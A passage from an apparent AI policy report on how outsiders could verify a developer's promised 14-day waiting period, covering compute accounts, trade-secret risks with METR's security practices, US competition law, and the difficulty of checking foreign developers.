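Compute accounts would not help much in checking the waiting period. Researchers can keep running experiments with older models throughout the 14 days, so total research compute need not fall. The figures in a share prospectus cover months at a time, which is too coarse to check a 14-day period. Compute accounts also cannot separate safety research from capability research, since both may use the same chips and the same kinds of experiment.

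### Trade secrets

Developers have reason to worry about leaks, because a stolen training method could help a rival more than the product would. Each additional person who reads about the method gives thieves another way to get it. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

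Evaluators can reduce the danger. METR (2026) reports that its staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, that it restricts which programs those devices can run, and that its researchers can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. At Anthropic, METR's researchers work on Anthropic's laptops, so the most sensitive records need never leave the company's systems. Inspectors of the waiting period would mostly need dates, hashes and project names, which would be of little use to a thief.

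### Competition law

A developer may slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to do so could be illegal. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a good motive may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

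Rivals can reduce the problem by lawfully lobbying together for a law that slows all of them, which they can then comply with without any agreement of their own. Until such a law exists, each company can make its own promise. Verification creates a smaller risk if companies show each other their training schedules, which are commercially sensitive. They could instead give the schedules to an evaluator that publishes only whether each company kept its promise. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would have to keep each company's information from the other.

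### Developers in other countries

Embedded evaluators at Anthropic cannot inspect DeepSeek or Moonshot, and all four companies in METR's pilot were American. Amodei includes authoritarian governments in the last step of his plan but warns that verifying their compliance would be difficult.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic waits 14 days without China's cooperation, which they would need if Anthropic had promised to wait only as long as Chinese developers did. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei tells those who fear falling behind that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security.

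Inspectors might be able to check an international agreement on the size of training runs through chip sales, electricity use and visits to data centres. An agreement on a waiting period would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need access to each developer's internal records, and Anthropic has only just begun to give such access to six people from a nonprofit in its own country.
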